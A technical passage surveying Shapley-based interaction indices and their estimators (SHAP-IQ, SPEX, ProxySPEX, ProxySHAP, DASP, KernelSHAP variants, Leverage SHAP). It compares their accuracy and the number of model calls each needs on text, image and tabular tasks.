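Indices can disagree about whether two inputs help or hinder each other. *Faith-Shap* gives the example of a job that requires at least two of 11 people. Each person on the team adds 1 to the output, and friction between each pair subtracts 0.1. The Shapley-Taylor index gives a pair +0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. The paper argues for the last value because it is close to the friction effect of −0.1.

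All three numbers are averages of the same quantities, with different weights. The interaction between two people is +1.9 if nobody else is on the team, since neither could do the job alone. It is −1.1 if one other person is there, and −0.1 if there are two or more. The +1.9 has a weight of 18% in the Shapley-Taylor index, 10% in the Shapley interaction index and less than 5% in Faith-Shap. No index of order 2 gives both the −0.1 that a manager adding people to a large team would want and the +1.9 that a manager with nobody yet would want.

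Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attributions disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is true of these indices, but a user can still choose one based on its intended use. The Shapley interaction index measures how much one input changes another's Shapley value. The Shapley-Taylor index separates what an input adds to the baseline from everything else. Faith-Shap is the natural choice for predicting the output on new masks.

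Computing a second index from the same outputs takes no extra model calls. If the exact Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores differ, the model must have interactions larger than the chosen order, and the remedy is to raise the order. At order 3, every index in the table gives the last function a score of 1 for the triple and 0 for everything else.

### Estimating thousands of scores

Higher-order interactions quickly produce too many scores to read. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Computing even one of these scores exactly would also require all 2¹⁰⁰ masks, so in practice one has to sample masks.

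Sampling random orders works less well for pairs than for single inputs. To estimate the Shapley interaction index, one draws an order and computes the interaction only for adjacent pairs, with the earlier inputs present. An order of 100 inputs therefore updates 99 of the 4,950 pairs. For the Shapley-Taylor index, one order updates every pair but takes about 5,000 model calls, because most of the masks needed are not on the path from the baseline to the full input.

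Fumagalli and colleagues avoid this waste by rewriting the index as a sum over masks. Their method, SHAP-IQ, multiplies each model output by a weight that depends only on how many inputs the mask keeps and how many of those belong to the group. For a pair, the weight is positive if the mask keeps both inputs or neither, and negative if it keeps exactly one. A single model call therefore updates the estimates for all 4,950 pairs.

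The method works for any index that satisfies additivity, symmetry and the null player property, and its estimates are correct on average. It runs the model on all of the smallest and largest masks if the budget allows, and samples from the others. The estimated scores still add up to the right total for n-Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor index, but not for Faith-Shap. The accompanying package, shapiq, extends the SHAP library to interactions.

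Estimates that share outputs still have sampling noise. With K samples, the probability of an error above ε is at most σ²/(Kε²) for each group separately, where σ² is the variance of one weighted output. Among 4,950 noisy estimates, some will be large by chance, and users are most likely to notice those. Fumagalli and colleagues also estimate the variance of each score, which helps to identify these chance results.

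Regression also shares model outputs among the pair scores. *Faith-Shap* reports that, for 15-word film reviews and the language model BERT, its index needed about 890 model calls by regression to bring the average squared error of the pair scores below 0.001. The Shapley-Taylor index needed 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960, both estimated from random orders. Because the comparison changes both the index and the estimator, it cannot show that Faith-Shap is inherently easier to estimate. With 100 inputs, a regression on single inputs and pairs has 5,051 coefficients, so it needs at least that many calls unless one assumes that most coefficients are zero, an assumption that methods for long inputs depend on.

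*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) instead fits a surrogate whose exact interactions are quick to compute. On small tabular datasets, this was 25 to 1,000 times faster than a regression-based version of SHAP-IQ at similar accuracy. However, the scores are exact only for the surrogate, and errors grow with the number of inputs in the group being scored. If the surrogate is off by at most 0.05 on every mask, a Shapley value can be off by up to 0.1 and a pair score by up to 0.2.

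Another shortcut is to score only pairs of inputs that already have large attributions. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for a sentiment classifier, using integrated gradients to pick the influential words. They found sensible interactions, such as one between the negation and "disappointed" in "won't be disappointed". But the filter relies on one score per input. In the exclusive-or function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, both inputs have an integrated gradient of 0, so the filter would discard the pair with the strongest interaction in this section's first table.

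### Every combination of five components

None of this is necessary when the number of inputs is small enough to test every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, studied agent scaffolding, the instructions and tools that developers add to a language model to help it work through a task in steps. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on 100 questions that require facts from several documents. Each combination received an average score from 0 to 1, based on word overlap with the correct answers. Here v(S) is the average score of an agent with the components in S, not the output for one input, but the mathematics is the same. With up to four steps per question, testing all the combinations took at most 12,800 model calls.

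For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the exact Shapley values were +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. The +0.028 for structured reasoning is an average over both gains and losses. Adding it to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. The best combination was tool use on its own, even though structured reasoning and reflection also had positive values.

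The Möbius coefficients are more informative. They are negative for tool use with structured reasoning (−0.12) and with reflection (−0.08), but positive for all three together (+0.175). Adding either structured reasoning or reflection to an agent that has only the tool lowers its score, while adding both brings the score nearly back, to 0.271.

Liu also fitted an additive model, which explained 91.6% of the variance across the 32 combinations and predicted left-out combinations better than a model with pairwise terms. Liu concludes that the interference between components is mostly additive. However, whether tool use was present accounts for about 86% of the variance by itself, partly because that component included the instructions for submitting an answer. An additive model can therefore fit very well and still be a poor guide for a developer deciding which components to add to the tool.

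Exact calculation removes the error from sampling masks, but not the noise in the outputs. The 95% interval for the three-way interaction runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu describes the finding as exploratory. Liu also repeated some combinations with ten random seeds. With the tool present, the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection was +0.126 in the original run, but only +0.045 when calculated from the ten-seed averages. The pattern also varied with the model. Adding reflection to tool use hurt the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 0.072 and helped the 70-billion-parameter one by the same amount.

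## How are interactions found among hundreds of inputs?

Liu could test all 32 combinations of five components, but a film review of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ masks. Limiting the size of the groups still leaves 499,500 pairs of words, 166 million triples and 8.25 trillion groups of five. A regression with a coefficient for each group would need trillions of model calls, unless most of the coefficients are zero. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction indices at about 20 inputs.

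The method SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) assumes that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few of them noticeably affect the output, and that most of those few involve only a handful of inputs. If so, SPEX needs to find perhaps a hundred groups among trillions, and it can do that without scoring the rest.

The most direct evidence for this assumption comes from small image classifiers, where Cheng and colleagues found short lists of interactions. They computed every interaction among the selected patches, so the result doesn't depend on a search method, but it covers only a few patches per image. There is also a proof of sparsity for networks whose outputs change smoothly as more of the input is masked. Cheng and colleagues call this proof partial, noting that it is hard to check whether a real network meets its three conditions and that it doesn't cover "and" and "or" interactions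 used together.

### The Fourier expansion

SPEX describes the network's outputs with a Fourier expansion, which has one coefficient F(T) for every group of inputs T:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of inputs in T that the mask keeps, so each term changes sign whenever one of its inputs turns on or off. F(T) is the average, over all 2ⁿ masks, of the output for each mask times the term's sign for that mask.

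For fever and cough, the coefficients are 3 for the empty group, −0.5 for each symptom and −2 for the pair. With both symptoms present, the formula gives the correct score, 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 2. Fever has a negative coefficient although it raises the sickness score on average, because its term is −0.5 without fever and +0.5 with it. Multiplying fever's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value of 1, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of −8.

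Möbius coefficients would be easier to read than Fourier coefficients, but they are more sensitive to noise. The Möbius coefficient for a group of five inputs adds and subtracts 32 model outputs, which makes independent noise about 5.7 times as large. A Fourier coefficient instead averages the noise over all the masks. Kang and colleagues say their earlier algorithm, which used Möbius coefficients, failed in practice for this reason.

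The squares of the Fourier coefficients, except the empty group's, also add up to the variance of the output across all masks. For the patient this is 0.25 + 0.25 + 4 = 4.5, and the pair accounts for 89% of it. So if a few coefficients account for most of the variance, a surrogate that keeps only those will predict most masked outputs well.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in every possible way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 masks. A combined mask keeps an input if an odd number of the chosen masks keep it.
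2. Run the network on the 256 masks and apply the Fourier formula to the outputs. This gives 256 numbers, called bins here, each of which is the sum of the coefficients of many groups. Any two groups share a bin with a probability of 1/256, so if few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
3. Flip the same set of inputs in all 256 masks, so that kept inputs are switched off and the others on, and run the network again. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. Repeat with other sets of flipped inputs.
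4. Repeat the first three steps with two new draws of eight masks.
5. Use the pattern of signs in each bin to identify the group with the large coefficient, then estimate its size.

The two symptoms show how this works with one mask instead of eight. If that mask keeps only fever, it gives two combinations, the empty mask and "fever", with outputs of 0 and 5. Half their difference, (0 − 5)/2 = −2.5, is the sum of the coefficients for fever (−0.5) and for the pair (−2). Flipping cough in both masks gives outputs of 5 and 2, and half their difference is +1.5. The sign has changed, so the coefficient with the larger magnitude belongs to a group that contains cough, which must be the pair. Undoing the sign change and averaging gives (−2.5 − 1.5)/2 = −2, the pair's exact coefficient.

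With 500 words, flipping one word at a time would take 500 repetitions. SPEX instead takes its flipped sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. With 50 of these sets, every group of up to five words has a different pattern of signs. The other coefficients in a bin can make some of the signs wrong, and the code can correct some of these errors. The basic decoder works if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. A refined version, which gives less weight to the signs of small values, can sometimes correct more errors.

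After SPEX identifies a group, it subtracts that group's coefficient from every bin that contains the group. This may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds no more groups.

A text of 500 words takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model calls. The number grows slowly with length. An input count between 12 and 36 requires 21,504 calls, and a count of about a thousand or more requires 43,008. The masks do not depend on earlier outputs, so all the calls can run in parallel.

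### Tests on reviews and questions

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews, with words as the inputs. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, answered 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. For HotpotQA, the inputs were sentences from Wikipedia articles. The DROP questions required counting, adding or sorting, and the inputs were the words of a paragraph.

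They measured how well each explanation predicted the network's outputs on 10,000 new random masks per example, using R², the share of the variance in the outputs that the surrogate explains. R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate and negative for one that does worse than always predicting the average. The index in the fifth column is Faith-Banzhaf, a version of Faith-Shap that weights all masks equally, at the highest feasible order.

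| Inputs | Model calls (thousands) | Coefficients found | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16–22 | 370 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22–28 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 100 | 0.76 | too slow | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 43 | 82 | 0.71 | too slow | 0.59 | −17.31 |
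| DROP, 32–63 words | 22–28 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 57 | 0.48 | too slow | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 22 | 96 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 73 | 0.63 | too slow | 0.53 | −0.31 |

Where scoring every group was feasible, SPEX was about as accurate as the best index, and slightly worse on some HotpotQA questions. Unlike the index, it also works on longer inputs. Its gain over LIME is large for short DROP paragraphs but only 0.05 for those of 256 to 511 words, which is small given that SPEX needs more than 35,000 model calls per paragraph.

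KernelSHAP's Shapley values may be correct despite its negative scores. Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text, while a random mask keeps about half of the words. Kang and colleagues don't find it surprising that the values predict half-masked texts badly.

The same table contains evidence for and against sparsity. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, about 114 coefficients explained 82% of the variance, fewer than the number of words. But SPEX found 370 coefficients for the shortest reviews, on average 37% of all possible ones, and only 82 for the longest. A review of a thousand words is unlikely to have fewer interactions than one of ten. SPEX probably finds a smaller share of them in long texts, which would also explain why R² falls.

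On the two question-answering tasks, SPEX usually left a third to a half of the variance unexplained. This could mean the language model has many small interactions, or SPEX had too few masks to find the larger ones. Results on HotpotQA questions with 8 to 15 sentences favour the first explanation. The average R² for this group was only 0.87, even though SPEX's mask budget exceeded the number of possible masks for questions with up to 14 sentences.

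A second test removed the inputs that each method ranked as most influential and measured the change in the network's output. For texts of 32 to 63 inputs, the inputs SPEX chose had a larger effect than those chosen by any other method tested on DROP and HotpotQA, and about the same effect as those chosen by the pairwise indices on reviews. For longer texts, SPEX did better than the methods that give one score per input.

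HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions from each method and calculated the share of their sentences that were labelled. SPEX had the highest share at every number of masks, ahead of Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at order 3. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. The measure is lenient, though, because an interaction consisting of a single labelled sentence gets the full score even if it omits the others. The labels also mark the sentences a person needs, while a language model may have learned part of the answer in training.

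### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

Tens of thousands of calls per explanation take a lot of computation for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of calls by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, the pairs inside it should usually have large ones too. They checked this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, running SPEX on each until R² exceeded 0.9. When a group had a large coefficient, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member did too.

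A hierarchy of Fourier coefficients is weaker evidence about the network than it may seem. If a function outputs 1 only when all three of its inputs are present, its Möbius coefficients for single inputs and pairs are zero. Yet its Fourier expansion has eight coefficients, one for every group within the three, each of size 1/8. We would therefore expect a hierarchy from any function of this kind. The hierarchy still helps the search, because the small groups lead to the larger ones.

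ProxySPEX draws masks that keep each input with probability 1/2, runs the network on the masked inputs, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about which inputs are present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, which takes no further model calls, and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough for the reviews and captioned images. A final regression adjusts the sizes of the kept coefficients if that improves the fit.

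A tree's coefficients are computed from its leaves upwards. At each question, half the sum of the two branches' values gives the coefficients for groups without that input, and half their difference ("no" minus "yes") gives the coefficients for groups with it. Suppose a tree asks about fever first and then cough. Without fever, the outputs are 0 and 5, which give 2.5 for the empty group and −2.5 for cough. With fever, the outputs are 5 and 2, which give 3.5 and 1.5. Combining the branches gives 3 for the empty group, −0.5 for each symptom and (−2.5 − 1.5)/2 = −2 for the pair.

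Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a Lasso regression that has one coefficient per input. They tested the methods on film reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words in total. For n inputs, they used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls for 100 inputs and 9,000 to 36,000 for 500.

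With these budgets, ProxySPEX explained roughly 15% to 25% more than the Lasso, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. SPEX matched the Lasso only at the larger budgets. On the reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for the image model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

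The same procedure works when the inputs are parts of the network. Butler and colleagues switched off 5,000 random sets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions for each set. They then kept the combination of heads that the fitted trees predicted would work best. On the remaining questions, the reduced model was more accurate than one whose heads the Lasso had chosen, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random choices. This is a fairly strong test, since the questions were new and the choice had practical consequences.

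### Correcting the trees' errors

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the network. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add a correction in a method called ProxySHAP. By additivity,

interaction in the network = interaction in the trees + interaction in the errors

where the errors are the network's outputs minus the trees' predictions. ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second by weighting the errors, in the same way that SHAP-IQ weights outputs. If the errors are a tenth the size of the outputs, the noise in this estimate is also about a tenth of SHAP-IQ's.

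It also calculates Shapley and other interaction indices directly from the leaves of the trees. ProxySPEX instead calculates them from Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow as 4ᵈ for a tree with d levels of questions. The direct calculation was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast, but it doesn't reduce the number of model calls.

The correction does not always help. For groups of k ≥ 2 inputs out of n, the upper bound on its variance grows as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. With 100 inputs and 10,000 masks, this ratio is 0.01 for pairs but 1 for triples. In experiments on 32 tabular datasets, the correction improved the scores for pairs with up to 90 inputs if the budget was large, but worsened the scores for triples above 30 inputs, even with large budgets. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of masks is far larger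 than nᵏ⁻¹.

The tests of ProxySHAP covered 54 datasets of tables, images, texts, molecules and synthetic functions, usually with 30 predictions explained from each. The error was the squared difference between the estimated and exact interactions, relative to the size of the exact ones. ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by orders of magnitude. The main exception was in estimating interactions between pairs when there were roughly 30 inputs and a large budget of model calls. KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression with a coefficient for every group of inputs, was sometimes more accurate there.

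Two features of the comparison favour ProxySHAP. First, for tables with more than 25 columns, Thies and colleagues explained tree ensembles so that they could know the exact interactions, and other trees can imitate such ensembles easily. They acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP's advantage persisted for neural networks. Second, they ran ProxySPEX with a default ensemble of 100 trees so that both methods would use the same one, although Butler and colleagues chose between 500 and 5,000 trees for each example.

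The test closest to current practice used CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image, with about 60 to 72 inputs per image-caption pair. Nobody can compute the exact interactions at that size, so Thies and colleagues measured how quickly the score changed as they added or removed inputs in each explanation's order. With budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 model calls on 200 pairs, ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the regression designed for this task. The best version of ProxySHAP left out the correction, which made the method take about ten times as long and did not improve the result.

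### Large groups and long lists

Suppose a prediction requires ten particular words, and removing any one of them lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Möbius expansion represents this interaction with one coefficient, but the Fourier expansion spreads it across 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024. SPEX would be unlikely to detect any of them, and its decoder is designed for groups of up to five. ProxySPEX would have the same trouble as LIME with ten superpixels, because its random masks hardly ever keep all ten words. The interaction accounts for a variance of only about 0.001 across random masks, so a surrogate can miss it and still have an R² close to 1, even though the interaction determines the prediction for the original text.

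ProxySHAP first draws the number of inputs to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. With ten words, one mask in 11 therefore keeps them all, on average. The trees also have to be deep enough, since an ensemble of trees with a depth of at most three cannot represent an interaction among more than three inputs. For tables with more than 1,000 columns, Thies and colleagues got their best results with 2,000 trees of depth three.

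Trees also handle interactions without a hierarchy poorly. In the exclusive-or function, splitting on one input does not improve the prediction until the tree also splits on the other, so the usual way of building a tree gives no basis for choosing either one first. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with a synthetic function that contained ten random groups of five inputs but none of the smaller groups within them. SPEX does not need a hierarchy, but it fails if the interactions are dense, because most of its bins then contain several large coefficients and the signs no longer identify any one group.

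Even a correct Fourier coefficient is hard to use as an explanation. Its sign depends on whether the group has an odd or even number of inputs, and its size is an average over texts with about half of their words missing. Converting the coefficients to Shapley values or interaction indices helps with the sign problem, but converting to the Möbius coefficient of a group of five multiplies any error by 32. The explanation may also list 200 groups. Both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues say that people find interactions slow or difficult to read and that better visualisations are needed. Neither paper tests whether readers can use the interactions.

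A more realistic use is to suggest what to change in the input. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley heads away from the five people on the track and there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards this answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model is overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by replacing the trolley with another vehicle.

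They did run such a test on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered correctly 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which says that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". This is a reason not to pull the lever, so it should make the right answer easier to find, but deleting the sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. Many of the scores in this sentence were for single words, although SPEX also found a three-way interaction within "you haven't yet".

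## How many model calls does an accurate estimate need?

The number of model calls needed depends on the number of inputs and how strongly they interact, and the time those calls take depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME explained a prediction of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, in under 3 seconds with 5,000 masks. Explaining a prediction for one image by Inception, a large image classifier, took about 10 minutes. If that run also used 5,000 masks, each call took about 0.12 seconds.

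Exact Shapley values take the most calls. Ancona and colleagues (2019) calculated them for a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs (age, sex and 16 voice measurements). Calculating the values for each patient took 2¹⁸ = 262,144 calls, and they put the practical limit at 20 to 25 inputs.

For larger inputs, the paper ran Shapley value sampling until the scores settled. This took about 800,000 iterations for each DNA sequence of 200 letters. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the paper reports 6 million evaluations in about 4 hours, but doesn't specify whether this covers one image or all 50. Sampling m orders of n pixels takes m(n − 1) + 2 calls, so 6 million evaluations would mean about 7,700 orders per image if they cover one image, or about 150 if they cover all 50. The standard error of a pixel's score would then be about 1% or 8% of σ, the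 spread of that pixel's marginal contributions. The difference matters because the paper used these scores as the correct answers when testing other methods.

Few users need that much precision. Captum's default of 25 orders takes 19,577 calls for 784 pixels and gives a standard error of σ/5.

### Fewer, larger inputs

Grouping the pixels into 50 superpixels reduces the number of calls for 25 orders to 1,227, a sixteenth as many. This is the simplest way to reduce calls, and it works with every method in this section. However, the scores no longer show any interactions between inputs in the same group. If fever and cough count as one input called "symptoms", a single extra call shows that this input raises the sickness score from 0 to 2. That score is exact, but it doesn't show the interaction of −8 between fever and cough.

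Grouping can also change the scores of inputs outside the group. The players A, B and C have Shapley values of 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33. If B and C always join together, A adds 7 when it comes first and 25 − 23 = 2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value falls to 4.5. This is because the three-way interaction of −5 becomes an interaction between A and the group, and A receives half of it instead of a third.

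### Averaging inside the network

DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation), a method by Ancona and colleagues, uses a network's weights to approximate the averages in the Shapley formula without running the network on individual masks. For each set size k, it estimates the average output over all sets of k inputs, with and without the input it is scoring. The difference is that input's estimated average marginal contribution at size k, and averaging these differences over all sizes gives an estimate of its Shapley value.

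A network's first layer adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. If the baseline is zero and the N weighted inputs have mean μ and variance σ², the sum over a random set of k of them has

mean kμ and variance kσ² × (N − k)/(N − 1).

For example, four weighted inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.5. The six possible pairs add up to 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which have a mean of 6 and a variance of 4.67, as the formula predicts. DASP treats such sums as normally distributed and passes their means and variances through the later layers, using known formulas for ReLU and pooling units.

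With N input features, using every set size takes a number of passes proportional to N², or about 615,000 for 784 pixels. DASP therefore uses only K evenly spaced sizes, which makes the number of passes proportional to KN. Each pass also takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary call because it propagates variances as well as means.

Ancona and colleagues compared DASP with other methods on the Parkinson's, DNA and digit networks. They measured the root mean squared error of the scores and the rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order. DASP was closer to the Shapley values than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion in all three tests. Shapley value sampling, which converges to the exact values, eventually overtook DASP but needed many more model calls to do so. DASP's error isn't guaranteed to reach zero, and because the method needs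 a special version of every layer in the network, it can't explain a model whose weights are private.

KernelSHAP did worse than plain sampling on the digit images. Ancona and colleagues speculate that its linear surrogate is poorly suited to complex models. KernelSHAP converges to the Shapley values of any model, linear or not, but a poor linear fit can slow the convergence.

### Where the sampling error comes from

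Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, derive one error formula for many estimators that draw masks independently. For m masks, the mean squared error of an input's score is approximately

(1/m) × variance of [ c(S) × (v(S) − h(S)) ]

where h is a surrogate for the network. The factor c(S) is the weight of v(S) in the input's Shapley value, divided by the probability of drawing that mask. It is positive if the mask keeps the input and negative if the mask switches it off. Liu and colleagues prove that the approximation is good once m is somewhat larger than n, by a factor that grows like a power of log n.

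An estimator can therefore save calls by using a surrogate that fits the network better or by drawing more informative masks. Some estimators use a surrogate implicitly. In KernelSHAP it is the fitted linear model, so the error depends on the part of the network's output that this model misses. This supports the explanation Ancona and colleagues gave for the digit images.

The benefit of a surrogate is clearest in an estimator that lacks one. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write KernelSHAP's scores as

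scores = A⁻¹(b − λ)

Here A is a table of how often each pair of inputs appears together in a mask, with each input's own frequency on the diagonal. The list b gives, for each input, the average of v(S) − v(∅) over the masks, counting masks without that input as zero. Subtracting the number λ from every entry of b makes the scores add up to the correct total.

KernelSHAP estimates both A and b from the sampled masks. But A does not depend on the network, so one can calculate it exactly. Doing so, with a small change to b, gives an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but this version needed between 24 and 1,300 times as many masks for the same accuracy in Covert and Lee's tests.

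If a network outputs 100 for every mask, all its Shapley values are zero. KernelSHAP returns zero because v(S) − v(∅) is zero for every mask, but the unbiased version averages the raw outputs of 100 and subtracts their expected contribution. If a sample of 100 masks keeps an input 52 times instead of the expected 50, its entry in b is 2 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues describe the unbiased estimator as having a surrogate of zero, so its error depends on the whole output. The original KernelSHAP may have a slight bias, but Covert and Lee found this bias negligible compared with the random error.

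### Why pairing works so well

Paired sampling runs the network on each mask and its complement. To see what this gains, we can write v as the sum of an even part and an odd part. The even part of v(S) is the average of v(S) and the output for the complement of S, and the odd part is half their difference.

The even part has no effect on Shapley values. Each set S without input i has a counterpart T, which contains every input outside S except i. Adding i to T changes the even part by the same amount as adding i to S, but in the opposite direction. The two changes have equal weight in the Shapley formula, so they cancel. In the exclusive-or function, every mask has the same output as its complement, so both inputs have a Shapley value of 0.

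For fever and cough, the odd part is −1 with neither symptom, 0 with one and +1 with both, so each symptom adds 1 whichever is added first. Pairing removes the even part, which caused the variation between +5 and −3 that made sampling so inaccurate.

Pairing gives exact results for all two-way interactions for the same reason. The odd part of the product of two on-off inputs z₁ and z₂ is (z₁ + z₂ − 1)/2, which has no interaction. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact for a network with only two-way interactions once the masks give the regression a unique solution. With n inputs, that takes n − 1 suitable masks and their complements, plus the baseline and the full input. This makes 2n calls, the same number as for one order and its reverse.

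Pairing doesn't help if the output is entirely odd, apart from a constant, which is why it made no difference for the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are present. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, with many samples, KernelSHAP's variance is never larger with pairs of masks than with the same number of single masks. But each pair takes two model calls, so in the worst case pairing doubles the number of calls needed for the same accuracy.

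Covert and Lee measured the gain on four tabular datasets, using 100 predictions from each. The table gives the number of masks each estimator needed to reach the same error, relative to the fastest.

| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Unbiased version, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
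| Unbiased version | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |

Pairing, a change of a few lines of code, made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. However, none of the models was a neural network. Three were ensembles of decision trees, and the breast cancer model was a logistic regression, for which pairing helped least.

### Orders or masks?

Paired orders and paired masks both converge to Shapley values, so the choice between them depends on how many model calls they need. Mayer and Wüthrich compared them on a function of ten inputs whose output is the exponential of a weighted sum. They found that scores from one order and its reverse varied clearly less than scores from one mask and its complement, but they counted 20 calls for the two orders and only two for the two masks. For the same number of calls, paired KernelSHAP, which uses paired masks, was more accurate.

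This result comes from a single function with random weights and does not hold for every model. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025), KernelSHAP had a lower error than permutation sampling on average over eight datasets, but its error on the breast cancer data was about twice that of permutation sampling.

Orders have another advantage when the output is a sum of parts that share no inputs. The scores from even one order add up to the correct total for each part, because changing an input affects only the part that contains it. KernelSHAP doesn't guarantee this. In Mayer and Wüthrich's two-part example, one pair of orders gave exact scores for the first two inputs, but KernelSHAP with 100 random masks and their complements scored one of them −0.86 instead of −0.82.

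### Drawing masks of every size equally often

KernelSHAP usually draws masks in proportion to their weights in the regression, which favours masks that keep very few or almost all of the inputs. With 100 inputs, nearly 20% of the masks keep or remove only one input. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic and instead sample masks according to their leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of data can affect a regression.

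Calculating these scores would normally require a table with a row for nearly every one of the 2ⁿ masks. Musco and Witter prove that here, a mask that keeps s of the n inputs has a leverage score of 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of masks of that size. The scores for each size add up to 1, so one can draw a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then draw a random mask of that size. With 100 inputs, only 2% of the sampled masks now keep or remove just one input. The regression corrects for the new probabilities and still converges to the Shapley values.

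The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, also uses paired masks and avoids drawing the same one twice. Its guarantee has two parts. With a number of calls on the order of

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ)

its regression loss is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible loss, with probability at least 1 − δ. The squared error of the scores is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. The number γ measures how badly a linear surrogate with the exact Shapley values fits the network. It is zero if the inputs don't interact and can be very large if they do.

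Under this guarantee, doubling the number of inputs only slightly more than doubles the number of calls needed, for the same γ. This helps with planning but does not give an actual budget, because the formula omits a constant and γ is unknown before the explanation is computed. Musco and Witter found in experiments that the error of all the regression methods rose with γ. They also note that later work has proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

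The next table gives the average error for four of their eight datasets, with a budget of ten masks per input. The error is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared Shapley values, so a value of 0.01 means that the overall error is about 10% of the size of the scores.

| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
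| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

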